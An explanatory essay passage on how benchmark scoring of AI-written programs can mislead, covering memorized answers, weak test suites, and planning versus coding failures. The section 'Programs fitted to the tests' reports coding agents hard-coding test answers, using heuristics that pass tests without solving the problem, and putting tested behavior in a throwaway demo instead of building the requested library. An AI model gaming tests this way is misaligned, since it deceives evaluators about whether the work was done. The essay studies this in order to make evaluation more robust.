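Final-answer scoring is more vulnerable to memorization, because a model needs to remember only one number. Moon (2026) reports a likely case in *The Price of Thinking*. A Claude Sonnet model set to low effort correctly answered two problems from the 2025 AIME in about ten tokens each, too few for written reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems at the same positions in the 2026 contest.

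Luck is a poor explanation, since two blind guesses would both be right only once in a million tries. A model can do some calculation without writing it down, but an AIME problem normally takes many steps. Moon calls the pattern "retrieval-like", but it covers only two problems, and the 2026 problems were different and may have needed more work.

A model that has memorized old answers may still be able to solve new problems. Claude Sonnet 5 made five attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2026 AIME, which took place after the end of its documented training data, and got 139 of 150 answers right. A high score on the 2025 contest would have been weak evidence of this ability, even though the model had it.

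Memory matters more for some models than for others. Ganeshan also gave the three models sequences that do follow a recurrence, and asked them for the next three terms and whether they recognized the sequence. Llama 3.3 70B correctly continued 5 of the 6 sequences it recognized and none of the other 14. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued 8 of the 10 it recognized and 4 of the 7 it didn't, while recognition made little difference to GPT-4o. The samples are small and recognition is self-reported, but an evaluator who saw only Llama's total of 5 out of 20 would have wrongly credited it with some ability to find rules.

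Requiring a program makes memorization harder without ruling it out. A table of 44 terms is more to remember than one number, and late terms defeat it. But a model can also memorize the rule. The encyclopedia's entry for the circle problem includes this line of Python:

```python
def A000127(n): return n*(n*(n*(n - 6) + 23) - 18)//24 + 1
```

A model that reproduced it from memory would pass every test, including the 1,000th term, without counting any crossings. Familiarity seems to help. In O'Malley and colleagues' results, GPT-4o got every tested term right for 48.8% of the oldest easy sequences but only 28.8% of the recent ones, while o3 did so for 74.6% and 68.4%. The oldest sequences may also be simpler, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

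### Wrong programs that pass

Popular programming benchmarks have too few tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which keeps HumanEval's problems but adds automatically generated tests, about 764 per problem according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). The new tests exposed many wrong programs that had passed the original tests.

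More recent measurements vary widely. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) describes a check of 216 repaired programs that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The LeetCode website's official judge rejected 4 of them, or 1.9%. The same paper cites a rejection rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 newly written programs.

Even official contest tests accept some wrong programs. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had AI agents write difficult tests for 106 problems from the contest website AtCoder and ran them on 20,375 programs by human contestants that the site had accepted. One agent's tests exposed 589 wrong programs, or 2.9%. Five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4%. The official tests were still better overall, catching 1,136 other wrong programs that the first agent's tests missed.

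The highest rate comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to change the code of a real software project to resolve a reported issue. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks and applied them to 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading AI agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the changes (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Earlier studies had found lower rates, and *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites 7.8% and 12.75%.

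| Programs that had passed | Share later judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Repaired programs, LiveCodeBench | 1.9% |
| Newly written programs, LiveCodeBench | 6.5% |
| Human contestants' programs, AtCoder | 2.9% with one agent's tests, 4.4% with five |
| AI agents' code changes, SWE-bench Verified | 19.8% |

If the stronger tests are right, 37.8% of the top agent's SWE-bench attempts were wrong or incomplete, and the original tests had passed 44% of those, or 16.6% of all attempts. Yu and colleagues explain that developers write such tests to check one particular fix, not to distinguish all correct fixes from incorrect ones. Wrong programs are easier to catch with a test suite for an integer sequence, because each input has exactly one correct output and the evaluator can check dozens of them. The SWE-bench rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many wrong programs pass a test like UTMath.

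Weak tests inflate the scores of weaker models most. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that an average of 8.27% of wrong programs passed all the tests, which fell to 2.11% after the researchers added more tests. If 8.27% of wrong programs pass, a model that correctly solves 20% of the problems would pass another 6.6% with wrong programs, so a quarter of its passes would be undeserved. For a model that correctly solves 90%, less than 1% of passes would be undeserved.

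### When stricter tests are wrong

Adding tests can also fail correct programs. After *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* added tests to 257 problems, fewer known-correct programs passed on 134 of them, although the drop was usually small. Xie and colleagues discarded 1,094 apparent discoveries of faulty programs because the only inputs that broke the program violated the problem's rules. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks because those tests checked for details of the reference solution that the task didn't require.

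An example in *SWE-ABS* shows how hard it can be to judge whether an added test is fair. The task was to change how a program passes a password to a database tool. The original test used a text password. Yu and colleagues added passwords of other types, such as whole numbers, and 25 of the AI agents' changes failed because they didn't convert the password to text. The reference solution does convert it. But the request, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention non-text passwords, so a reader could see the new test as either a fair edge case or an unstated requirement.

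An evaluator who adds tests has to check both whether they miss wrong programs and whether they reject correct ones. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) measures how many deliberately broken programs a set of tests catches and what share of the tests a correct program passes.

### Programs fitted to the tests

Models have more opportunity to exploit tests they can see. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and left most of the tests in a file the agents could read and edit. It held back up to ten tests per problem.

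On the 145 problems with clear instructions and valid tests, hard-coding was rare. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, wrote one program with hard-coded test answers, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote three. None of the four passed the hidden tests. But 30 of Claude Code's programs used a heuristic, a method that works for many inputs but doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, such a program might search properly when the input is small and always return 0 when it is large. Three of these 30 programs passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the tests rarely covered the inputs they fail on.

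On the other nine problems, the tests were faulty or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these problems and Claude Code on three. Solutions without hard-coding couldn't reliably pass those tests, so a high rate of hard-coding may reflect the test suite as much as the model.

Reading the code worked better than hidden tests. When GPT-5 judged Codex's and Claude Code's programs on the clear problems, it caught every program that people had confirmed as hard-coded or heuristic, and it wrongly flagged one legitimate program. However, there were only 12 confirmed cases to test the judges on, and people didn't read every program the judges had cleared.

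Larger software tasks give agents other ways to satisfy the tests. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked agents to build a reusable software library and gave some of them access to the tests. Those agents put the tested behavior into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. A test of the output couldn't reveal this, because the demonstration program worked.

### Which defenses work

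The circle problem shows why an evaluator needs more than one defense:

| Program | The 44 listed terms | Later terms | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| `doubling` | Fails from the sixth term | Fails | Finds the error only if the reader checks the rule |
| `stored` | Passes | Fails | Shows the table at once |
| Formula copied from memory | Passes | Passes | Looks like a correct solution |

Hidden tests are an easy first step. All the hard-coded programs for clear problems in *EvilGenie* failed them, and lists that had passed hundreds of times failed once the trains were renamed. Hidden tests help less when their inputs resemble the visible ones, as the three successful heuristics showed. Testing a hidden selection of the encyclopedia's 44 terms wouldn't stop a model that has memorized them all from passing.

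Testing late terms of a sequence keeps a program from passing with a stored table of answers, because the table would have to be impractically long. It also catches rules that fit the early terms but fail later. Yang and colleagues chose UTMath's late terms to test efficiency, so a correct but slow program can also fail on them.

Reading the code is still necessary to find a lookup table that covers all the tests or a heuristic whose errors the tests don't catch. A language model can do most of this reading, preferably with a person checking a sample of the programs it clears as well as the ones it flags.

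Only fresh problems keep a model from passing with a memorized solution, whether the evaluation scores final answers, as on a new AIME, or programs written for a new integer sequence. Fresh problems are easiest to find where a community keeps producing them. The encyclopedia of integer sequences gains about 30 entries a day, but some are small variations on old sequences, so an evaluator would need to check that a familiar formula doesn't already solve them.

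## Whether good reasoners lose marks for weak coding

A program can fail a unit test because the model misunderstood the problem, or because the model had a correct plan but made a mistake in the code. Code-output scoring gives zero in both cases, so a model that reasons well but programs badly could rank below one that reasons less well.

### Planning and coding as two factors

If a program passes only when both the plan and the code are correct, a model's pass rate is

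pass rate = P(correct plan) × P(correct code | correct plan)

The second factor is the share of the model's correct plans that it turns into passing programs. Suppose model A finds a correct plan for 80% of the problems and implements 60% of those plans correctly, while model B finds a correct plan for 60% and implements 90% of them correctly. Model A passes 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the problems, and model B passes 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Code-output scoring therefore ranks model B first, although its rate of finding correct plans is 20 percentage points lower.

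The formula ignores programs that pass despite a wrong plan, which is reasonable if the tests are thorough. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 write plans in plain language for the 11 problems of a university programming exam, and then write programs from their plans. An expert who had won a medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics marked the 22 plans without knowing which model had written them. None of the 7 wrong plans led to a passing program, while 12 of the 15 correct ones did. Separating the two models gives both factors:

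| Model | Correct plans | Correct plans that led to a passing program | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 9 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 11 | 4 of 6 | 36% |

GPT-5 was ahead on both factors, so the ranking didn't reverse, and 11 problems are too few to estimate either factor well. But DeepSeek-R1 had a clear implementation failure on one problem. Its plan matched the official solution, but its program converted numbers to text for every check and ran out of time.

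### Giving every model the expert's plan

Marking plans by hand is slow, so Hadhoud and colleagues also separated planning from coding by giving models the plan. They collected 83 problems from contests and university exams held between 2017 and 2025, each with the judges' full set of tests and an explanation of the solution written by the person who set or tested the problem. They avoided problems from the major programming websites, which models are more likely to have seen in training.

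They gave 19 models one attempt at each problem under three conditions. The model wrote a C++ program directly from the problem, wrote its own plan first and then the program, or received the expert's plan. These are the pass@1 scores for seven of the models:

| Model | No plan (%) | Own plan (%) | Expert's plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 83.1 |
| o3 | 51.8 | 45.8 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 45.8 | 72.3 |
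| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9 | 45.8 | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 19.3 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.2 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 37.7 |

The expert's plan raised the average by 14.5 points, so many of the original failures happened because the models lacked a good plan. But models still failed 62% of the time when given the plan. On the hardest third of the problems, the plan raised the average only from 8.0% to 16.5%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better in every column.

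Writing a plan first made almost no difference on average, but it helped some models and hurt others. DeepSeek-R1 gained 17 points, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 41.0% to 31.3%. Hadhoud and colleagues suggest that writing down a flawed plan can commit a model to it. As with the two-turn prompts in UTMath, how an evaluator asks for the code can change a model's score by more than the gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

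The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 is reassuring for people who support requiring code output. DeepSeek-R1 scored 12 points higher without a plan, but Sonnet scored 5 points higher when both models were given the same expert plans. DeepSeek-R1's original lead therefore probably came from better planning, and it scored higher despite its weaker coding.

Dividing a model's score without a plan by its score with the expert's plan estimates how often the model finds a plan for the problems it can code. Those problems differ from one model to the next, so the ratio is not a fair comparison of planning ability. It is 46% (21.7/47.0) for Claude Opus 4 and 65% (15.7/24.1) for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B is unlikely to be the better planner. With the expert's plan, Qwen3-8B passed 42% of the easiest third of the problems and 7% of the hardest third, so the problems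 it could code were mostly easy ones, which are also easier to plan.

### What a failure with the expert's plan means

Hadhoud and colleagues go too far in attributing all the failures that remain under the expert's plan to implementation, because an expert's plan can leave some of the reasoning to the reader. The experts wrote for experienced contestants and assumed knowledge of the standard techniques. One described a slow method and left the faster one as an exercise. A model that fails to fill such a gap has failed at planning, even though it received a correct plan.

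DeepSeek-R1's results also count against this interpretation. It passed 38 problems with its own plans and 36 with the expert's. On the easiest third, it passed 23 of 26 with its own plans and 17 with the expert's. If the expert's plans had left no reasoning to do, the model could have done better with its own only by chance. The expert who marked the exam found one of DeepSeek-R1's plans easier to follow than the official one, and the models' plans were generally longer and more explicit.

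Of 4,731 responses across the three conditions, 91 counted as programs that wouldn't compile even though they contained no C++. The model had refused the problem, stopped after explaining the solution, or written in Python. These responses aren't evidence of weak coding. They are too few to affect the averages much, but most came from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they could noticeably lower those two models' scores.

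A failure under the expert's plan therefore shows that a model couldn't turn that description into a correct and fast program, but not whether the obstacle was a missing step in the reasoning, C++ or the time limit.

A more detailed plan leaves the model less to work out. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating Language-Coding from Problem-Solving*, gave models pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps and loops without following the rules of any programming language. DeepSeek-R1 produced the pseudocode from popular solutions to recent LeetCode problems. With it, GPT-4o-mini passed 89% of the problems in Python, whereas the larger GPT-4o had passed only 13.3% of the contest problems with the expert's plan. The contest problems were harder, so the level of detail explains only part of that gap, but pseudocode does specify many details that a prose plan leaves out. The number of failures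 counted as coding failures therefore depends on how detailed a plan the evaluator provides.

### Weak coders and less familiar languages

Wu and colleagues tested ten models, most of them small, on 333 problems in three programming languages. Pseudocode raised the average pass rate from 38% to 75% in Python, from 35% to 66% in C++ and from 28% to 46% in Rust, a language that is less common in training data. Here are some of the pass rates with pseudocode:

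| Model | Python (%) | C++ (%) | Rust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 91 | 85 | 75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89 | 82 | 63 |
| Phi-3.5-4B | 51 | 35 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 | 31 | 15 |

GPT-4o-mini lost 26 points between Python and Rust although it had a complete plan in both. The two smallest models changed places, with Phi ahead in Python and Llama ahead in Rust. The pseudocode for each language came from a solution in that language, but the source language made little difference. When Wu and colleagues had models write Rust from plans based on Python or C++ solutions, the average stayed between 44% and 47%. The differences between columns are therefore mostly differences in coding, and a test that required Rust would greatly underrate the planning ability of all four models.

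But Python isn't always the safest choice. Hadhoud and colleagues found that nearly every model did worse in Python than in C++ on the contest problems. Python programs run more slowly, so they often exceeded the contests' time limits even when the method was correct. A model that writes better Python than C++ may still score lower in Python if the evaluator keeps time limits meant for C++.

Small models are the clearest case of good reasoners losing marks for weak coding, but some stronger models code better than they reason. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had programming olympiad medalists review, line by line, 125 failed programs by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by human contestants with similar ratings. The model's programs contained 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic and 25 fewer in its implementation than the humans' did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that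 precise coding contributes more to such models' high scores than superior reasoning does.

That follows from the product formula. If a person and a model pass equally often but the model codes more reliably, the model must find correct plans less often. Scoring code would then overstate o3-mini's reasoning relative to people's. The study doesn't show whether it would also do so relative to other models, which may code just as reliably. Zheng and colleagues annotated only o3-mini's programs, although they report that informal checks of other models showed a similar pattern.

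Some of o3-mini's mistakes also reflect the test conditions. Its programs failed on the problems' sample inputs 45 more times than the human programs did. People can run their code on those samples before submitting it, but o3-mini could not run code.

A model may also lose a correct plan while writing its response. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut off the responses of Qwen3 reasoning models early and sampled new continuations. This raised accuracy on HumanEval from 64.6% to 78.2%, which they take as direct evidence that writing at length corrupts initially correct plans. But their method also takes a majority vote over eight continuations, so some of the gain may come from the vote rather than from stopping early.

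### Direct answers against programs

The experiments with supplied plans compare different ways of writing code. In their first study of formalizers, Amonkar and colleagues instead tested six models on the same problems with and without a requirement to write code. They used 100 problems from each of four datasets, which covered calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic puzzles. Each model answered every problem directly, in Python, and in Python code for the Z3 solver.

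Requiring code lowered scores in about two thirds of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The paper's abstract gives the number as 15, but the figures in its main text add up to 16, with 12 of 16 for reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the others. On trip planning, programs consistently did worse than direct answers.

Programs also did poorly on large problems, although a computer did the searching. In 10 of the 12 combinations the researchers examined, the Python programs succeeded less than half as often on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest.

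The models that lost marks weren't always the weakest coders. Qwen2.5-32B, the weakest of the six models overall, did better with programs than with direct answers. Its code was presumably no better than the stronger models' code, but it was bad at searching for a solution itself, so it had more to gain from a computer's help. Early work on writing programs found gains for a similar reason. Gao and colleagues raised Codex's accuracy at counting objects in a list from 73.0% to 96.7% by having it write programs. But OpenAI had trained Codex on code, so this result is weak evidence about models that code badly. Whether a model gains or loses depends on how well it codes compared with how well it solves the problem unaided. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues' mixed results from forcing models to use code are consistent with this.

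Few programs failed to run, which critics of coding tests might not expect. Those that did often misused functions from the Z3 library. Amonkar and colleagues let models revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no solution, which fixed most of these failures. The larger problem was programs that ran normally but printed a wrong plan. The researchers read 80 faulty programs by Qwen3 and GPT-5 and found that most misstated a condition in the problem, which caused 95% of Qwen3's errors. Some gave the wrong time for a meeting, and one treated a start time as an end time.

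### Whether a misstated constraint is a coding error

Consider the meeting between Ana and Ben again, and suppose the problem describes Ben's morning as one appointment from 10 to noon. A model writes this program:

```python
ana = {9, 10, 13}
ben = {*range(10, 11), 15}
print(next(h for h in range(9, 17) if h not in ana | ben))
```

The program prints 11, when Ben is busy. In Python, `range(10, 11)` contains only 10, because a range stops before its second number. The model may have correctly determined that Ben was busy until noon but misused `range`, which would be a coding error. Or it may have misread the appointment as ending at 11, in which case the code matches its reasoning. The program is the same either way, so reading it can't show which mistake the model made.

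Ye and colleagues would count both mistakes as parsing errors, but a model also has to parse the problem when it answers directly. If misreading caused all these errors, they should also appear in direct answers, and requiring code wouldn't lower the score. Requiring code usually did lower the score, which suggests that some of the errors arise when models translate their understanding into code.

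That inference isn't conclusive. A model that answers in prose can reread the problem before it settles on an answer, while a program uses whatever conditions the model gave it. A direct answer can also be right by luck when the misread condition doesn't affect the chosen time. Some programs probably do reflect a misreading, like those in Amonkar and colleagues' later study that repeated a wrong answer from the trace.

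An evaluator could often tell a coding error from a misreading by asking the model about the condition, such as whether Ben is free at 11. If the answer is no but the program treats him as free, the error arose in the code. If the answer is yes, the model misread the problem. Amonkar and colleagues didn't ask such questions, so the 95% figure can't be divided between coding errors and misreadings.

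How to mark these errors depends on the purpose of the test. Copying 9:16 where the problem gives 9:18 has little to do with reasoning or programming, but it would still matter to someone relying on the schedule. If the aim is to test whether a model can plan a day of meetings, losing every mark for one miscopied number is as harsh as losing every mark for an arithmetic slip in a final answer.

### Format penalties in stronger models

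Research on simpler formats suggests how much of the loss comes from having to follow a format while reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter requirements lowered accuracy further. These formats label the parts of an answer and don't compute anything, so the drop in accuracy isn't a measure of programming skill.

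The penalty has since disappeared in some models. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models with four formats on mathematics, science and logic. When the prompt merely asked for a format, all six models with public weights lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.6 points on average. Of the four closed models, the oldest, GPT-5 nano, also lost accuracy, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 1.2 to 2.5 points.

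A heavier format can still be costly. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used difficult competition problems and a JSON format that required the model to record its understanding of the problem, the known values, its approach and a check of every step:

| Model | Ordinary prose (%) | JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 34.3 |

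Sonnet and Haiku scored nearly the same in prose but 36 points apart in JSON. Critics of requiring code describe this kind of unfairness, although JSON is much simpler than a program. Haiku scored 80.7% when it had to give the same details in prose, so most of its loss came from the format rather than the longer instructions. The length limit cut off many of Haiku's JSON answers. That limit, the heavier format and the harder problems may explain why Lee and colleagues found no penalty for the same model. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even with four times the length limit.

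Fan argues that the strongest models also lose accuracy when a problem is near the limit of their ability. The evidence is thin. On AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven answers out of 133. Fan also cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Both studies found that most of the loss disappears if the model reasons freely first and then puts its answer into the required format. In Fan's test, Haiku scored 54.3% when it answered directly in the required format, 82.0% when it reasoned first, and 89.0% in prose. Reasoning models normally write a long trace before their program, so this format penalty should be small for them. But the way an evaluator collects the response can prevent a model from reasoning first. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a function call,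 the model usually wrote no reasoning, and its score fell from 60% to 10%.

Strong models still lose marks when they have to use an unfamiliar language. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, had three models write general programs for 100 problems in scheduling, packing and similar areas, and ran them on 4,577 instances. Two of their conditions used the same solver, but the model stated the constraints in Python with the OR-Tools library in one and in MiniZinc, a language designed for this purpose, in the other.

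| Model | Python with OR-Tools (%) | MiniZinc (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 70.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.9 | 30.0 |

The gap seems to come from programs failing to return a usable answer, rather than from misunderstanding the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex's programs returned a usable answer for 78.6% of the instances with Python and only 56.5% with MiniZinc. Of the answers returned, 89.3% were correct with Python and 92.4% with MiniZinc. The MiniZinc programs more often crashed, ran out of time or printed something in the wrong form. Some of the slow ones may have stated the constraints inefficiently, which is partly a matter of insight into the problem, but the same models did better in Python.

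Asking for fast code can also lower a model's score. When Wang and colleagues told the models to make their programs efficient, the typical program became only 3% to 12% faster. DeepSeek-V3.2's score with OR-Tools fell from 43.9% to 36.5% because the model sometimes added shortcuts that ruled out correct solutions. The two stronger models' scores with OR-Tools hardly changed. Prompts that ask for the fastest solution, as UTMath's do, may therefore lower the scores of some models that could have written a correct program.

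### Making the test fairer

Evaluators can measure reasoning by marking the plan itself. Hadhoud and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge every plan with the expert's plan as a reference. It agreed with the human expert about whether the method was correct on 18 of the 22 exam plans. For all 19 models, programs were more likely to pass when the judge had approved the plan. But marking plans gives up the main advantage of code, that a computer can test it objectively. A vague plan may look correct because the reader fills in the missing steps. Four disagreements in 22 are also too many for ranking models that score within a few points of each other.

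Yang and colleagues proposed for UTMath that one fixed model implement every plan, which keeps the objective test. Hadhoud and colleagues tried three models as coders with plans written by five stronger models. Every coder did at least as well with another model's plan as with its own, and often much better. In some cases, a weaker model passed more tests with a strong model's plan than the strong model had passed with its own code. Those strong models would score higher with a fixed coder, which supports the claim that they had been losing marks for their coding.

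As with UTMath, a capable coder may repair a bad plan. GPT-5 passes 67.5% of the contest problems without a plan, so if it were the fixed coder, many programs could pass regardless of the plan. Claude Sonnet 4 would be a better choice in this respect. It passes only 16.9% without a plan but 48.2% with the expert's, the largest gain of any model, so its success depends more on the plan it receives. It would also fail to implement about half of the good plans, but this would be equally unfair to every planner. The evaluator could measure how much a coder repairs by giving it some plans with deliberate mistakes.

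Allowing repairs is easier, though some kinds of feedback could reveal something about the answer. An error message about a crash or a missing bracket helps the model fix its code without doing so. Wang and colleagues allowed up to four rounds of revision and checked only that the program ran, finished in time and printed a valid form of output. Most repairs fixed crashes, formatting errors and timeouts, which are the failures an evaluator would want to remove from a test of reasoning. These repairs wouldn't help with a misstated constraint, because the program would still run without an error.

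A more lenient approach is to tell the model that its answer was wrong and let it revise. In a small experiment with four models, Hadhoud and colleagues gave the models only the verdict, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded", and allowed up to five revisions. Revising the code raised scores more than revising the plan did. But a model told that its answer was wrong can also try a different method, so the final score no longer separates coding from reasoning. The extra attempts also give lucky guesses more chances to pass.

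Letting the model choose its language would avoid the worst losses from Rust or MiniZinc. The evaluator would have to set a separate time limit for each language, so that a correct Python program doesn't fail for being slower than a C++ one. The languages offered should also leave the same work to the model, which Z3 and ordinary Python don't. Free choice wouldn't necessarily favor Z3, since Amonkar and colleagues found that Python did better in 15 of their 24 combinations.

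Finally, an evaluator can collect both a direct answer and a program for each problem and report both scores. The problems where only one of the two is correct are more useful than the difference between the average scores. If the direct answer is right but the program fails, a person can check the program for an implementation error. If only the program is right, the model probably made a mistake while calculating or searching. People need to review only these problems, which is much less work than marking every plan.

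Where problems come with a reference solution, the evaluator can also test the model with the plan supplied. *Pseudo2CodeQA* (2026) includes a description, pseudocode, a reference program and tests for every problem, so a model can be given the description, the pseudocode or both. A model that fails with the description but passes with the pseudocode probably lacked a plan. One that fails even with the pseudocode may have had a good plan of its own, so its failure on the original problem is weak evidence about its reasoning.
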